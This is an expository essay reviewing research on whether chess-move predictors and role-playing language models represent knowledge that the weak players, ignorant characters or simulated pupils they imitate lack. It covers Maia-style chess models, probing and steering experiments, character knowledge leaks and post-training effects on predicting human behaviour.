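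Real text also contains many false claims that sound true. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested models at different points in training. It showed them claims that were obviously true or false, then asked about surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. During training, the models switched back and forth between answering based on what was true and what sounded true, rather than improving steadily.

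## Does a model that predicts weak chess players know what they miss?

Krestnikov invented the errors in his experiments, so he could control them. Chess players make real mistakes, which researchers can measure almost as precisely. People have played more than a billion games on Lichess, a free website that records every move and the time left on each player's clock.

Every player has a rating, which rises after a win and falls after a loss, and rises more after a win against a stronger opponent. In the Elo system, the ancestor of the one Lichess uses, a player rated d points above an opponent should score on average

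1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 200 points therefore means a score of about 76%. In 2020, the average rating on Lichess was 1525, with 5% of players below 1000 and 10% above 2000.

Researchers can also compute how good each move was, using chess programs called engines, which have played better than any human for about 20 years. Researchers convert the evaluations of Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, into a player's chance of winning, and count a move as a blunder if it lowers that chance by at least 10 percentage points.

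A model trained on these games learns to predict the move a person played, good or bad. The best move follows from the position, just as 85 follows from 37 + 48. Telling the model the best move therefore improves its predictions only if it can't work out that move itself. The question is whether a model predicting a weak player works out what the player missed.

### Strong engines and weak players

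The usual way to make an engine play worse is to limit how many moves ahead it looks. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) tested whether engines weakened this way play like weak humans. The 15 versions of Stockfish it compared chose the same move as the human player in 33% to 41% of positions. Every version matched strong players more often than weak ones, and the strongest versions were the best at predicting players of almost every level, including players far weaker than the engine. Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself, matched up to 46% of human moves, but no version matched one level of player much better than another.

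McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg then trained nine networks, together called Maia, to predict human moves. Each learned from 12 million games between players in one rating band, from 1100–1199 up to 1900–1999. The networks correctly predicted 46% to 53% of moves, and each did best on players near its own band. The network trained on the strongest players was the least accurate of the nine on the weakest players, predicting 46% of their moves.

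Knowing good moves helps predict weak players, because they play many good moves. This probably explains why strong versions of Stockfish predicted them better than most weak versions. But the engines had no information about which mistakes people make, while Maia could learn this from the games.

Maia also predicts moves without calculating ahead. When the researchers added a small search through possible continuations, like the one a strong engine uses to work out what should come next, its accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points. Showing it the 12 moves that led to the position, six by each player, raised its accuracy by about 3 points.

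*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine networks with one trained on 169 million games between players of all levels. The new network takes a position and both players' ratings, so researchers can change the ratings while keeping the position the same. Averaged over three groups of players, it correctly predicted 53.3% of moves, compared with 51.4% for the best single Maia network.

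Maia-2's predictions also change more smoothly with rating than those of the nine separate networks. In 27% of positions, the probability it gave the correct move rose with every increase in rating, compared with 1% for the separate networks. Changing the rating of the player to move altered the predicted move in at most 22% of positions, so in most positions Maia-2 predicts the same move for a beginner as for an expert.

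### How well can models predict blunders?

All these models predict good moves more accurately than bad ones, but many blunders are still predictable. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues report in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that when a player makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen to be captured, Maia predicts the exact move more than a quarter of the time.

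Predicting whether a player will blunder is a different task from predicting the move. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained a separate network for it and tested it on equal numbers of blunders and other moves, so that guessing would be right half the time. The network was right 67.7% of the time when given only the board, and 71.7% when also given the players' ratings, the time left and Stockfish's evaluation of the position. The Maia networks did far worse at this task. For positions that had come up repeatedly, a larger network predicted with 76.9% accuracy whether more than a tenth of players had blundered there.

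Newer models predict moves better overall. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which matched 57.1% of moves on a test where Maia-2 matched 52.0% and the original Maia 51.6%. Maia-3's input includes the seven previous positions as well as the current one. But neither its training data nor this test included moves made after a player's clock had fallen below 30 seconds.

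*Otter* (Kumar S, 2026) describes a model that uses the clock and the last 20 moves. In a different test, it matched 55.2% of moves, and its accuracy rose from 49.5% for players rated below 1100 to 57.4% for those in the 1900s. Even for the weakest players, the move played was among the model's five most probable 86% of the time.

According to Kumar S, Otter systematically underpredicts blunders because they are rare and so have little weight in training. But the way researchers measure accuracy also hides blunders that a model has anticipated. Suppose that 80% of players find the best move in a position, 12% make one blunder and 8% make another. A perfect predictor gives the three moves these probabilities. Its most probable move is always the best one, so a test based only on that move counts every blunder as a failed prediction. Log loss, by contrast, is higher on average when a model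 gives rare blunders too little probability, so it doesn't reward ignoring them.

A fairer test is to sample moves in proportion to the model's probabilities and count the blunders. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (Dziwniel and Lu, 2026) did this with two models that differed mainly in whether their input included the clock. In positions where the players had less than 5% of their starting time left, the players blundered in 11.6%. The model with the clock blundered in 11.4%, and the one without it in 9.5%. When the first model's input was changed to show plenty of time, its rate fell to 9.0% on the same boards.

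So a model trained on human moves can make about the right number of blunders, even in difficult conditions. But it could have the right overall rate while overestimating the chance of a blunder in some positions and underestimating it in others.

Dziwniel and Lu also trained a larger model with access to the clock. It beat Maia-3 by 1.3 percentage points overall and by 4.9 when players had almost no time. Maia-3 had not trained on such positions, so the comparison is uneven, but giving the new model clock information from random positions removed 4.3 of the 4.9 points. The improvement therefore came mostly from information about time pressure, a cause of mistakes that the players could see for themselves, so predicting blunders better doesn't always take more knowledge of chess.

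### Imitators that outplay their sources

The Maia network trained on games by 1100-rated players plays much better than they do. It plays on Lichess as the bot maia1, which has had ratings of 1446 in blitz, where each player has a few minutes for the whole game, and 1605 in classical, which is much slower. If these ratings were directly comparable with those in its training games, the bot would score between 88% and 95% against an 1100-rated player. The comparison is only rough, because Lichess rates each speed separately and Maia's training games mixed several speeds.

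Anderson and colleagues explain that playing this network is like playing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out. Always playing the most probable move removes mistakes that differ from player to player, as it did with Abreu and colleagues' simulated sources. The network also had fewer mistakes to copy, because its training data excluded moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock.

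In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation by training models on games between players below a maximum rating. They varied a setting called temperature, which controls how a model turns its probabilities into moves. At a temperature of 1, the model samples moves in proportion to their probabilities, and near 0 it almost always plays the most probable one. Models trained on games with a maximum rating of 1000 or 1300 played at around 1500 when the temperature was close to 0.

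The researchers also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that a perfect imitator can't do this at a temperature of 1. If k players are equally likely to have made each move, and player i chooses move y in position x with probability fᵢ(y|x), a perfect imitator learns their average:

f(y|x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y|x)

If a model imitates a mix of players, its expected score is the average of their scores, which can't be higher than the best player's. Lowering the temperature turns this average into something like a majority vote, which can beat every individual if their mistakes differ. Most of the benefit came from a small share of positions where the choice of move mattered a lot. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outplay them, which the researchers link to less variety in its training data.

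Playing better than 1100-rated players therefore doesn't show that a model has learned something they all miss. Its better moves may be the ones those players choose most often. But the model can't look up what most players did, because almost every position after about the fifteenth move is new. It must have learned something general about which moves people choose, entirely from games by weak players. An individual player may lack this knowledge even though the players collectively have it.

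### A direction for skill

*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) studied a model that was more like a small chatbot than a chess engine. It learned to predict the next character in games written as text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". Karvonen gave it no rules, no picture of the board and no player ratings. Even so, a probe could identify what was on each square from the model's internal state with 99.6% accuracy.

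Another probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 69.3% on an untrained network, so some of this information was easy to read from the text, but training made it much clearer. Estimating a player's skill helps the model predict which kinds of moves to expect.

To test whether the model used this estimate, Karvonen averaged its internal states over 2,000 games by strong players and over 2,000 by weak ones, then subtracted the weak average from the strong one. Adding this difference to the model's internal state should make the model predict stronger play, and subtracting it should make the model predict weaker play.

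Against the weakest setting of Stockfish, rated about 1300, the model scored 69.6%. Adding the skill direction raised this only to 72.3%, while subtracting it lowered the score to 11.9%. Adding it helped much more when each game began with 20 random moves, raising the score from 16.7% to 43.2%.

A likely explanation is that random moves look like the work of very bad players, so the model predicts more bad moves. When Karvonen applied the skill probe to 4,000 of these games, the probe classified 99.4% as low-skill. Adding the direction countered this effect and recovered ability that the model's ordinary moves didn't show. The score of 43.2% was still well below the model's score from the normal starting position, so either the direction didn't recover all of that ability or strange positions are harder for other reasons.

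The experiment shows that a model can play badly because it infers that the players are weak, but not that it had to learn better moves to predict weak players. The players in the training games had an average rating of 1690, so the model had plenty of better play to learn from.

### The same position at different ratings

*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) investigates what Maia-2 represents when it predicts a weak player's blunder. Setting a low rating might remove information from the model's internal states, or it might leave the information there but reduce its influence on the move.

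Researchers ran Maia-2 on positions from Lichess at each of its 11 rating settings, from below 1100 to 2000 and above. They kept a position only if the model predicted a blunder at the lowest setting, then switched to the best move at some higher setting and did not switch back. This left about 1.15 million positions.

The researchers then trained probes for 172 concepts that a program could check from the board. Most concern a particular square, for example whether the piece on it has more attackers than defenders. Others include forks, in which one piece attacks two valuable pieces at once, and chances to capture the opponent's queen. Each probe's data had equal numbers of positions with and without its concept, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

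The probes averaged about 96% accuracy, and their accuracy barely changed with the rating. For a typical concept, the standard deviation across the 11 settings was 0.57 percentage points. Probes trained at the highest setting were still about 93% accurate on states from the lowest. So the model represented the threats in much the same way whether or not it predicted that the player would respond to them.

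A probe could be reading information that the model never uses. To see whether the low-rating states could support better moves, the researchers retrained only the output layer, which turns the model's final internal state into scores for each move. They trained a separate output layer for each of 71 concepts, using positions where the best move dealt with that concept and the move predicted at the lowest rating setting didn't. In one version, they trained the layers on states from every rating setting. In another, they trained them only on states from the highest setting and tested them on the lower ones.

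They also tried changing the internal states without retraining Maia-2. A tool called a sparse autoencoder breaks a state into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers amplified the features most closely associated with a concept and, for comparison, random features. The table gives the results for rating settings below 1200, on positions not used in training.

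| Change to Maia-2 | How often it chose the best move |
|---|---|
| None | 14.4% |
| Random features amplified | 16.3% |
| Relevant features amplified | 42.7% |
| Output layer retrained on states from the highest rating only | 80.0% |
| Output layer retrained on states from all ratings | 82.8% |

After the model was retrained on all ratings, the share of blunders fell from 52.5% to 8.0% at the settings where the original model had missed the best move. Amplifying the relevant features changed the probes' average accuracy by less than 1 percentage point. Jiao and colleagues conclude that Maia-2 still represents these concepts at low ratings but uses them differently. They don't claim that this is the only way it adapts to a player's skill, or that language models do the same.

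### How much the recovery shows

The contrast looks larger than it would in ordinary games because the selection includes only positions where the model plays a wrong move at the lowest setting and the best move at the highest. The starting figure of 14.4% must therefore come entirely from the other setting in that band, 1100–1199. The results also don't cover positions that are too hard for Maia-2 at every rating. They are still informative, because setting a low rating could have removed the information needed for the best move.

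Maia-2's design makes the model less likely to discard information that weak players don't notice. The first part of the network processes the board without the players' ratings, so its output is the same for beginners and experts. The ratings affect only the later stages, where they change which features of the position the model attends to. Information about attacked pieces can pass through these stages even if a low rating reduces its influence. A model that received the ratings from the start might have learned to leave that information out for weak players.

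Another problem is that the training positions give each retrained output layer part of the answer. One concept, for example, is that an enemy piece on the square d5 has more attackers than defenders. The researchers selected positions where the best move dealt with this, possibly by capturing the piece. An output layer trained only on such positions could improve a lot just by favouring captures on d5. It would still need information from the internal state to pick the best capture, but not to identify d5 as the important square.

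When Jiao and colleagues tested the retrained layers on positions selected for other concepts, the layers did worse on average than the original model at ratings of 1200 and above. The researchers take this as evidence that the recovery is specific to each concept and doesn't come from a generally stronger way of choosing moves. We would also expect this result if each layer had learned to rely on its hint. Amplifying features gives the model a similar hint, because the researchers already know which concept matters, and a weak player might also find the best move if told to look at d5.

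The low-rating states therefore contain enough information to find most of these moves once something directs attention to the right threat, but the model may not have identified the best move before predicting a worse one. To test whether it had, researchers could train one output layer on positions of every kind and see whether it finds the best moves without being given the relevant concept.

The choice of concepts also matters, because all 172 depend only on the current board, while many blunders are mistakes about what will happen several moves later. Tang and colleagues had already probed for a broader judgement, Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position. After the rating entered the network, the internal states encoded this evaluation less well when the rating was set low than when it was set high. They encoded simple facts, such as whether a player could capture the queen, about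 equally well at both settings.

These findings are compatible. At a low rating, Maia-2 may represent some of what weak players miss, such as an attack on a knight, as clearly as it does at a high rating, but represent other things they miss, such as who is winning, less clearly.

Maia-2 may not need even the remaining knowledge to predict weak players. It learned from players of every rating, and it needs to recognise threats to predict the strong ones. It was also trained to predict which moves are legal and who wins the game. So it would probably represent attacked pieces even if weak players never noticed them.

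### Training only on weak players

Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment on a model trained without any strong play. Maia's 1100 network and Zhang and colleagues' model trained on players rated up to 1000 are candidates, although their designs differ from Maia-2's. A cleaner comparison would train two copies of Maia-2 on the same number of positions, the first using games from players of all ratings and the second using only games from players rated below 1100, then retrain both output layers on the same best moves. Retraining the output layer of an untrained network in the same way would show how much a new output layer can achieve by itself.

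If both trained copies did about equally well, a model could learn the threats weak players often miss from those players' games alone. If the copy trained on weak players did much worse, most of the knowledge recovered from Maia-2 would probably have come from stronger players' games. A small gap would be hard to interpret, because strong players' games might also teach the model more about chess in general.

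Success wouldn't mean that the model knew something no weak player did. An 1100-rated player sees many attacks on the queen and overlooks others, so a model needs to recognise such attacks to predict the player's moves. Similarly, it needs the right answer to a sum to predict a pupil who usually adds correctly but occasionally forgets to carry.

However, a model doesn't need to learn a difficult combination that no player in the training games ever notices, if none of their moves depend on it. If one player in five finds the combination, the model needs to recognise it to give the right move a probability of 20%. The experiment should therefore use threats that weak players notice at different rates. If the model learns about threats by predicting the players, its representations should be best for threats they often notice, and poor or absent for threats they never notice.

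Even then, the model might learn about a threat from its consequences. A player who overlooks an attack on the queen may lose it on the next move, and then lose the game. If a model is trained on both players' moves and the result, recognising the danger can help it predict what follows even if it doesn't help predict the blunder, just as a predictor may need 85 for the teacher's correction but not for the pupil's 75. Researchers could separate these two uses by training another copy to predict only the next move from the current position, using only positions where the opponent hasn't just made a serious mistake. That copy would never have to predict how anyone punishes a blunder, so anything it learned about threats would have to come from the moves of players who were facing them.

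## Why do models playing ignorant or mistaken people say too much?

At a low rating setting, Maia-2 plays a weak player's blunder even when its internal state could support a better move. Language models that play ignorant people often do the opposite and let the character use knowledge that only the model has. *Revealing and Mitigating the Challenge of Detecting Character Knowledge Errors* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2024) gives an early example, in which GPT-3.5 played Isaac Newton and was asked about Marie Curie, who was born 140 years after Newton died. The character denied that she was a scientist of his time but still knew about her work in chemistry.

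People also find it hard to set aside what they know when they reason about someone who knows less. A teacher may skip a step in an explanation because it seems obvious. Psychologists call this the curse of knowledge. Susan Birch and Paul Bloom wrote about it in 2007 in connection with false beliefs, like Maxi's belief about the chocolate. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) tests whether language models show the same bias.

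### A secret in Spanish

In one of Zhang's scenes, a video-game character who speaks no Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse. A companion asks what they said. The model playing the character receives the Spanish sentence and a list of the languages the character knows. The model can translate the sentence, but the character shouldn't know what it means. Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model, had the character answer that the mechanics were talking about a mirror in the warehouse.

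A character might mention a warehouse by luck, so each of the 480 scenes has a twin that differs only in the hidden object and place. Zhang takes the percentage of replies that name their own scene's object or place and subtracts the percentage that name the twin's. If the basement is the hiding place in one version and a model guesses it in both, the two guesses cancel out. A score of 100 points means every reply named its own scene's object or place and none named the twin's.

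Eleven open-weight models averaged 66.7 points when the speech was in a language the character didn't know, and 72.2 when it was in English but marked as inaudible to the character. Every model scored above 45 in both cases.

Most of these models could correctly state what the character perceived. When Zhang showed them the same scene and asked, out of character, whether the character could hear and understand the speech, ten of the 11 were right in at least 87% of the foreign-language scenes. In the scenes that a model had read correctly, the average leak was 68.4 points, no lower than before. Two models often misread the mark for inaudible speech, so some of their leaks came from misunderstanding the scene. But in one reply, the character said "I can't understand a word they're saying" and then added "Something about the parking lot, though," which revealed what the speech was about.

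The models also leaked hidden actions and private messages, and the leaks affected what characters did. When a character had to choose between two places to search, it was 49 to 63 points more likely to choose a place if the secret pointed there than if the secret pointed to the other place.

### Why a leak is a bad prediction

A leak shows that the model has the information and that the information affects its output, but not that the model needed it to write the character. A character who speaks no Spanish would give the same answer whether the mechanics had mentioned a mirror or a glove in Spanish, so knowing which one they mentioned doesn't help a good predictor predict that answer.

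It shouldn't do any harm either, because a good predictor would ignore it, but these models often failed to.

Suppose an author's ignorant characters never reveal such a secret, but a model gives a total probability of 0.7 to replies that do. That leaves 0.3 for the replies the author might write. The model's average penalty is then 1.74 bits (log₂(1/0.3)) higher than if it had ruled out the leaks and kept the other replies in the same proportions. A model that leaks is therefore worse at predicting any author who keeps characters consistent. Zhang didn't compare the replies with human writing, so we don't know how large this penalty is in practice.

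Leaks are harder to identify when the character's answers depend on the truth. A pupil who usually carries when adding will often be right, so one right answer from a simulation of that pupil isn't a leak. The simulation goes wrong if it is right too often, or right about things the pupil should misunderstand.

### Models that keep the secret

Zhang also tested six proprietary models on the main scenes, and five rarely leaked. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 never scored above 1 point, Claude Opus 5.5 never above 5.4, and Gemini 3.1 Pro never above 9. When the character could understand the speech, these five models reported it in about 99% of replies, so their low scores weren't simply due to refusing to answer.

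The sixth, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scored 26 points on foreign speech at its lowest reasoning setting but only 3 at a high one. Extra reasoning didn't help most of the open-weight models. Size alone doesn't explain the difference either, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open-weight model, leaked as much as the smaller ones.

Some models avoided leaking speech the character hadn't heard only when the input had a particular format. Gemma-4-31B scored 51 points for leaking such speech in Zhang's first set of scenes but close to 0 in a second set, which described the scene more simply. When Zhang changed only the layout of the second set's scene descriptions to match the first, Gemma's leakage score rose from 0 to 62. On 96 new scenes, the same change raised it from 0 to 96. For Qwen3.8-27B, another open-weight model, the description of the character mattered most, and changing it raised the score from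 9 to 68.

When Zhang combined four such changes, Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 0 to 21 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 0.5 to 13, while the other four proprietary models stayed at or below 1. So a model that keeps secrets in one format may not have learned a general rule about what characters can know. The four that stayed low may have learned such a rule, or they may fail in formats Zhang didn't try.

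### Pupils who recover too easily

Zhang's characters only have to lack a fact, but a simulated pupil has to hold on to a wrong idea while a teacher tries to correct it. Researchers use such pupils to train teachers and to test AI tutors, and neither works well if the pupil drops a misconception at the first hint.

*Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026) tested this with problems such as 182 − 125. A pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger one gets 63 instead of 57. The researchers told a model to play a pupil who had given the wrong answer, then sent it one of three kinds of feedback. Targeted feedback addressed the pupil's misconception, misaligned feedback addressed a different misconception on a similar topic, and generic feedback said only that the answer was wrong.

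Let F_T, F_M and F_G be the shares of pupils who then gave the right answer after targeted, misaligned and generic feedback. The selective flip score is

F_T − ½(F_M + F_G)

A pupil scores 1 if only the relevant explanation can persuade them, and 0 if they recover equally often whatever the teacher says. The table shows four of the seven models that Do and colleagues tested, on arithmetic problems with known misconceptions.

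| Model | Right after targeted feedback | Right after misaligned feedback | Right after generic feedback | Selective flip score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 73% | 68% | 59% | 0.09 |
| Llama3.3-70B | 91% | 89% | 73% | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-4B | 94% | 93% | 92% | 0.01 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% | 94% | 93% | 0.02 |

No model scored above 0.14 in any version of the test, even when instructed to consider whether the feedback was relevant. Models that could solve the problems without guidance were the least selective. This is partly because a model that is right 93% of the time after generic feedback has little room to improve after targeted feedback. But the result also fits the researchers' explanation that the models treat any correction as a cue to solve the problem again.

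In one case, Qwen3-80B-Thinking played a pupil who received feedback about the wrong misconception. The pupil still corrected the answer, reasoning that absolute values can't be negative, although only the feedback targeting the pupil's actual misconception had mentioned this.

The test has two weaknesses. The instructions gave the model the pupil's wrong answer but not the misconception behind it, so the model had to infer the misconception. The test also didn't measure how real pupils respond. A child who hears "That's not correct, try again" may well find the mistake, so a realistic pupil might score well below 1.

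To address the first weakness, Do and colleagues had the models explain the wrong answer before receiving any feedback. Several of the stronger models gave coherent explanations that matched the intended misconception, but abandoned it later in the conversation as readily as before.

### When the instructions describe the misconception

Models do better when told exactly what the character gets wrong. Yeltekin and Bauer (2026) wrote 60 questions with the help of an AI model for *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?*, two for each of 30 known misconceptions about the programming language Python. One question involves a line of code that checks whether a list has any items and whether its first item is 1. Python stops after the first check if the list is empty. A beginner who thinks it always makes both checks would expect an error, because an empty list has no first item.

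In one test, 13 models were told to answer as a beginner with a given misconception. Claude Opus 5 chose the beginner's answer 96.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 95%, although both answered all 60 questions correctly when they weren't playing a beginner. These two models knew the right answers and could still answer as the beginner would.

The task was easier than playing a pupil in conversation, because the beginner's answer was always among the choices. Half of the questions were true or false, so a model could get the beginner's answer to those by reversing the right one, without representing how the beginner thinks.

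Yeltekin and Bauer report that models trained specially on code tended to return to the correct answer. The clearest case is Qwen3-coder, which gave the beginner's answer 45% of the time, compared with 86.7% for a general model of the same size. Its written reasoning began with the misconception, then switched to solving the problem. But the gap was small for a pair of 14-billion-parameter models, and in a 7-billion-parameter pair, the coding model imitated the beginner more often than the general model did. So the evidence that training on code causes models to leak the correct answer comes mainly from one pair.

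A detailed profile is less effective in a long conversation. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) studied simulated children that teachers use for practice, and classified their departures from their profiles in 130 conversations. Each profile describes what the child knows, how they reason and what they get wrong. The child showed knowledge or methods they shouldn't have had in 66.9% of the departures in third-grade subtraction, 55.4% in fifth-grade science and 36.5% in first-grade addition. In another 8% to 12% of departures, the child noticed their own misconception or learned from the teacher when the profile ruled this out.

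These figures show that when the simulation fails, the child is usually too competent. They don't measure how often this happens, because the researchers chose only conversations with at least one departure.

The researchers then took cases where GPT-5.3-chat had leaked and gave models the teacher's question again. In the subtraction task, GPT-5.3-chat leaked 61.7% of the time when it saw only the question and 90% when its instructions included the earlier conversation. In the science task, the rate rose from 21.6% to 47.1%. Most of the other models also leaked more with the conversation. More capable models generally leaked less, but comparisons with GPT-5.3-chat are unfair because it had already failed in every case used.

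The finding that more capable models leak less seems to conflict with Do and colleagues' results, where the models that were better at solving problems were worse at keeping their misconceptions. The instructions may explain the difference. Xu and colleagues, like Yeltekin and Bauer, gave each model a description of the child's misconceptions, while Do and colleagues gave only a wrong answer. A more capable model can follow an explicit description better, but if it has to guess what the pupil believes, it may use its greater skill to solve the problem correctly instead.

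### Does the model understand the mistake?

One possible reason a model leaks the truth is that it doesn't understand the character's mistake well enough, so it gives the correct answer instead. Ross and Andreas found that one model answered 92.4% of mathematics questions correctly, but gave the wrong answer that a specified misconception would produce only 66.3% of the time. For another model, the figures were 74.1% and 40.6%.

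Models may also lack information about which mistakes are common. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of the bugs produced by students and by GPT-4. GPT-4 produced an unrealistic mix of bugs without guidance, but a realistic one when the researchers described common errors and how often students make them. The model could write the bugs, but it lacked, or didn't use, information about their frequencies.

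Models do reproduce some human errors without being told to. Suppose someone is either quiet and clever or tall and athletic, and you learn that she is quiet. She may not be clever, since a tall athlete can be quiet too, but people are tempted to conclude that she is. The erotetic theory of reasoning proposes that people make such errors because they keep the alternative that best matches new information and drop the others too soon.

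Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, generated 383 problems on which this theory predicts that people will commit a fallacy. They gave the problems to 38 models and calculated the share of each model's wrong answers that matched the predicted fallacy. Models with better ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers, tended to have a higher share (a correlation of 0.36), but they didn't get more of the problems right. Reversing the order of the premises, which often prevents the fallacy in people, also prevented many of the models' fallacies, including 65% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

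This is weaker evidence about prediction than it may seem, because Richardson and colleagues asked the models what follows, not what a person would say follows. The fallacies are therefore the models' own mistakes. A model that makes the same mistake as a person can reproduce it without being able to give the correct answer. To show that a model can both predict the fallacy and answer correctly, researchers would need to ask it both questions about the same problem.

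A poor understanding of mistakes can explain unrealistic pupils, but it can't explain most of the leaks in Zhang's scenes. A model playing a character who doesn't understand Spanish has no complicated error to reproduce, and most of the models could say that the character didn't understand. A poor understanding of mistakes also doesn't explain why Do and colleagues' stronger models gave up misconceptions they had just described well.

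### Training to be right

Another explanation is that developers train assistants to give correct and helpful answers, and the assistants keep doing so when they play a character. Zhang measured leakage at 81.7 points when the companion asked what the speakers had said, and at 52.7 when the companion asked only whether the character had caught it. We would expect a model trained to be helpful to leak more when asked directly for the secret, but the characters often revealed it even when nobody had asked.

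Models also seem to predict that people will choose more rationally than they do. Suppose someone can take either $4 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. The gamble is worth $5 on average, but many people would take the $4. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, had models predict people's choices in 9,831 similar problems. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, the correlation between its predictions and the option with the higher average value was 0.94. For the people's actual choices, it was 0.48. The researchers also asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, and these predictions were closer to the human choices.

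Assuming that people are rational still helps predict their choices. GPT-4-Turbo's predictions had a correlation of 0.60 with human choices when it answered directly and 0.64 when it reasoned first. But its average squared error also rose, from 0.137 to 0.160, partly because after reasoning it predicted that everyone would choose the same option. Knowing which gamble is better helps predict people who often choose it, but it is a mistake to be too confident that they will.

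These were all post-trained models from 2024, so the experiment can't show whether post-training was responsible. Comparisons between base and post-trained versions of the same model are more informative. Binz and colleagues found that post-training made models worse at predicting people, especially in experiments on language and reasoning. They suggest that base models capture the biases in human reasoning, which training for correct answers then overwrites.

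*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on 10,050 human decisions in games such as bargaining and the prisoner's dilemma. The players met the same opponent over several rounds, so they could reward cooperation or punish a bad offer. The base model predicted their decisions better than its post-trained counterpart in 213 of 235 usable comparisons.

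The result reversed when people made a single decision. Post-trained models did better by about four to one on one-round games and by about two to one on choices between lotteries. They were also better at predicting the first round of longer games. Shapira and colleagues think post-training moves predictions towards what people should do, which makes the predictions more accurate when people roughly do that, but less accurate once grudges and reputations matter.

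In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference in ordinary conversation. Post-trained models gave their own replies much higher probability than what people wrote, while base models gave both roughly similar probability.

Base models aren't always available, and most studies of simulation use post-trained ones. *SimBench* (2025) reports that leading models are especially bad at reproducing people's answers when these involve traits or beliefs that conflict with the models' training. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that as models became newer and larger, their answers became more human-like on questions about economic preferences, but often more rational on questions about beliefs.

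Post-training often makes models worse at predicting people, but this isn't direct evidence about leaks, because neither Zhang nor Do and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions. The proprietary models that leaked least are also post-trained, so post-training doesn't have to cause leaks and may be able to prevent them.

### The habits of fiction

Zhang suggests a third explanation. Novels often translate foreign speech for the reader and describe things that the characters fail to notice. A model trained on many novels may therefore tend to include information that the characters lack when it continues a scene.

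To test this, Zhang asked models to write the character's line as the scene's author instead of playing the character. They leaked almost as much, at 76 points for foreign speech and 81 for unheard speech, compared with 82 and 87 in role-play on the same questions. When the models narrated the scene, they revealed the secret at 95 and 97 points.

The narrator's figures are unsurprising, because a narrator can tell the reader what was said in Spanish. But a competent novelist wouldn't have a character who speaks no Spanish give the translation. The habits of fiction can explain the leaks only if the model also confuses what the narrator may reveal with what the character may say. The similar results for authors and role-players fit that explanation, but they would also fit any other cause that affects both kinds of writing.

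Another of Zhang's results fits poorly with this explanation. Leaks fell by 25.8 points when the input was made more like a story, by describing in prose that the character couldn't hear instead of marking this in a data field. A better test would give base models passages from unpublished novels and measure whether they predict that characters will reveal what only the narrator has told the reader.

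The explanations could all be partly right, but each implies different results. If the model lacks a good description of the error, providing one should help, as it did for GPT-4's bugs. If assistant training is the cause, base models should reveal less of what the character doesn't know in the same scenes. If the cause is fiction in the training data, base models should reveal it too, and changing the mix of stories they are trained on should change how much they reveal.

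### Controlling what the model sees

The most reliable way to stop the leaks in Zhang's scenes was to keep the secret out of the model's input. Zhang's system had a record of what each character could perceive, and it replaced hidden events with what the character could still observe. If Alex secretly put a key in a drawer, another character's input might say only that Alex appeared to put something away. This reduced the average leak from 60.7 points to zero, and characters still reported what they were allowed to know.

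Deleting the hidden event also stopped the leak, but the character then mentioned the observable part of the event in only 32% of replies, compared with 100% when the system rewrote the event.

Asking the model to filter was less reliable. Zhang had models list what the character could perceive and then answer from the list. This cut leaks by 64.7% on average, but some models put the secret in the list. GLM-4.7-Flash did so in 91% of its lists for foreign speech, so its character still had access to the secret.

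This method can't hide what a model learned in training. The answer to 37 + 48, for example, isn't in the input, so developers can't delete it. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, call this problem the competence paradox. Developers ask a broadly capable model to act as someone who knows only part of a subject, but the model can't really "unknow" the rest. Yuan and colleagues recommend that developers specify what knowledge the simulated pupil can use at each moment, where its errors come from and how teaching changes them. This gives the model a clear target and researchers something to test, but Xu and colleagues' simulated children leaked knowledge they weren't supposed to have, despite having such profiles.

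If post-training is part of the problem, developers can also have a base model write the replies. Kang and colleagues have a base model write several possible replies and a post-trained model choose the best one without editing it. This combination gave the best overall accuracy and variety in their tests of simulated conversation. They didn't design it to stop leaks, though, and the post-trained model could still choose a reply that is too clever for the character.

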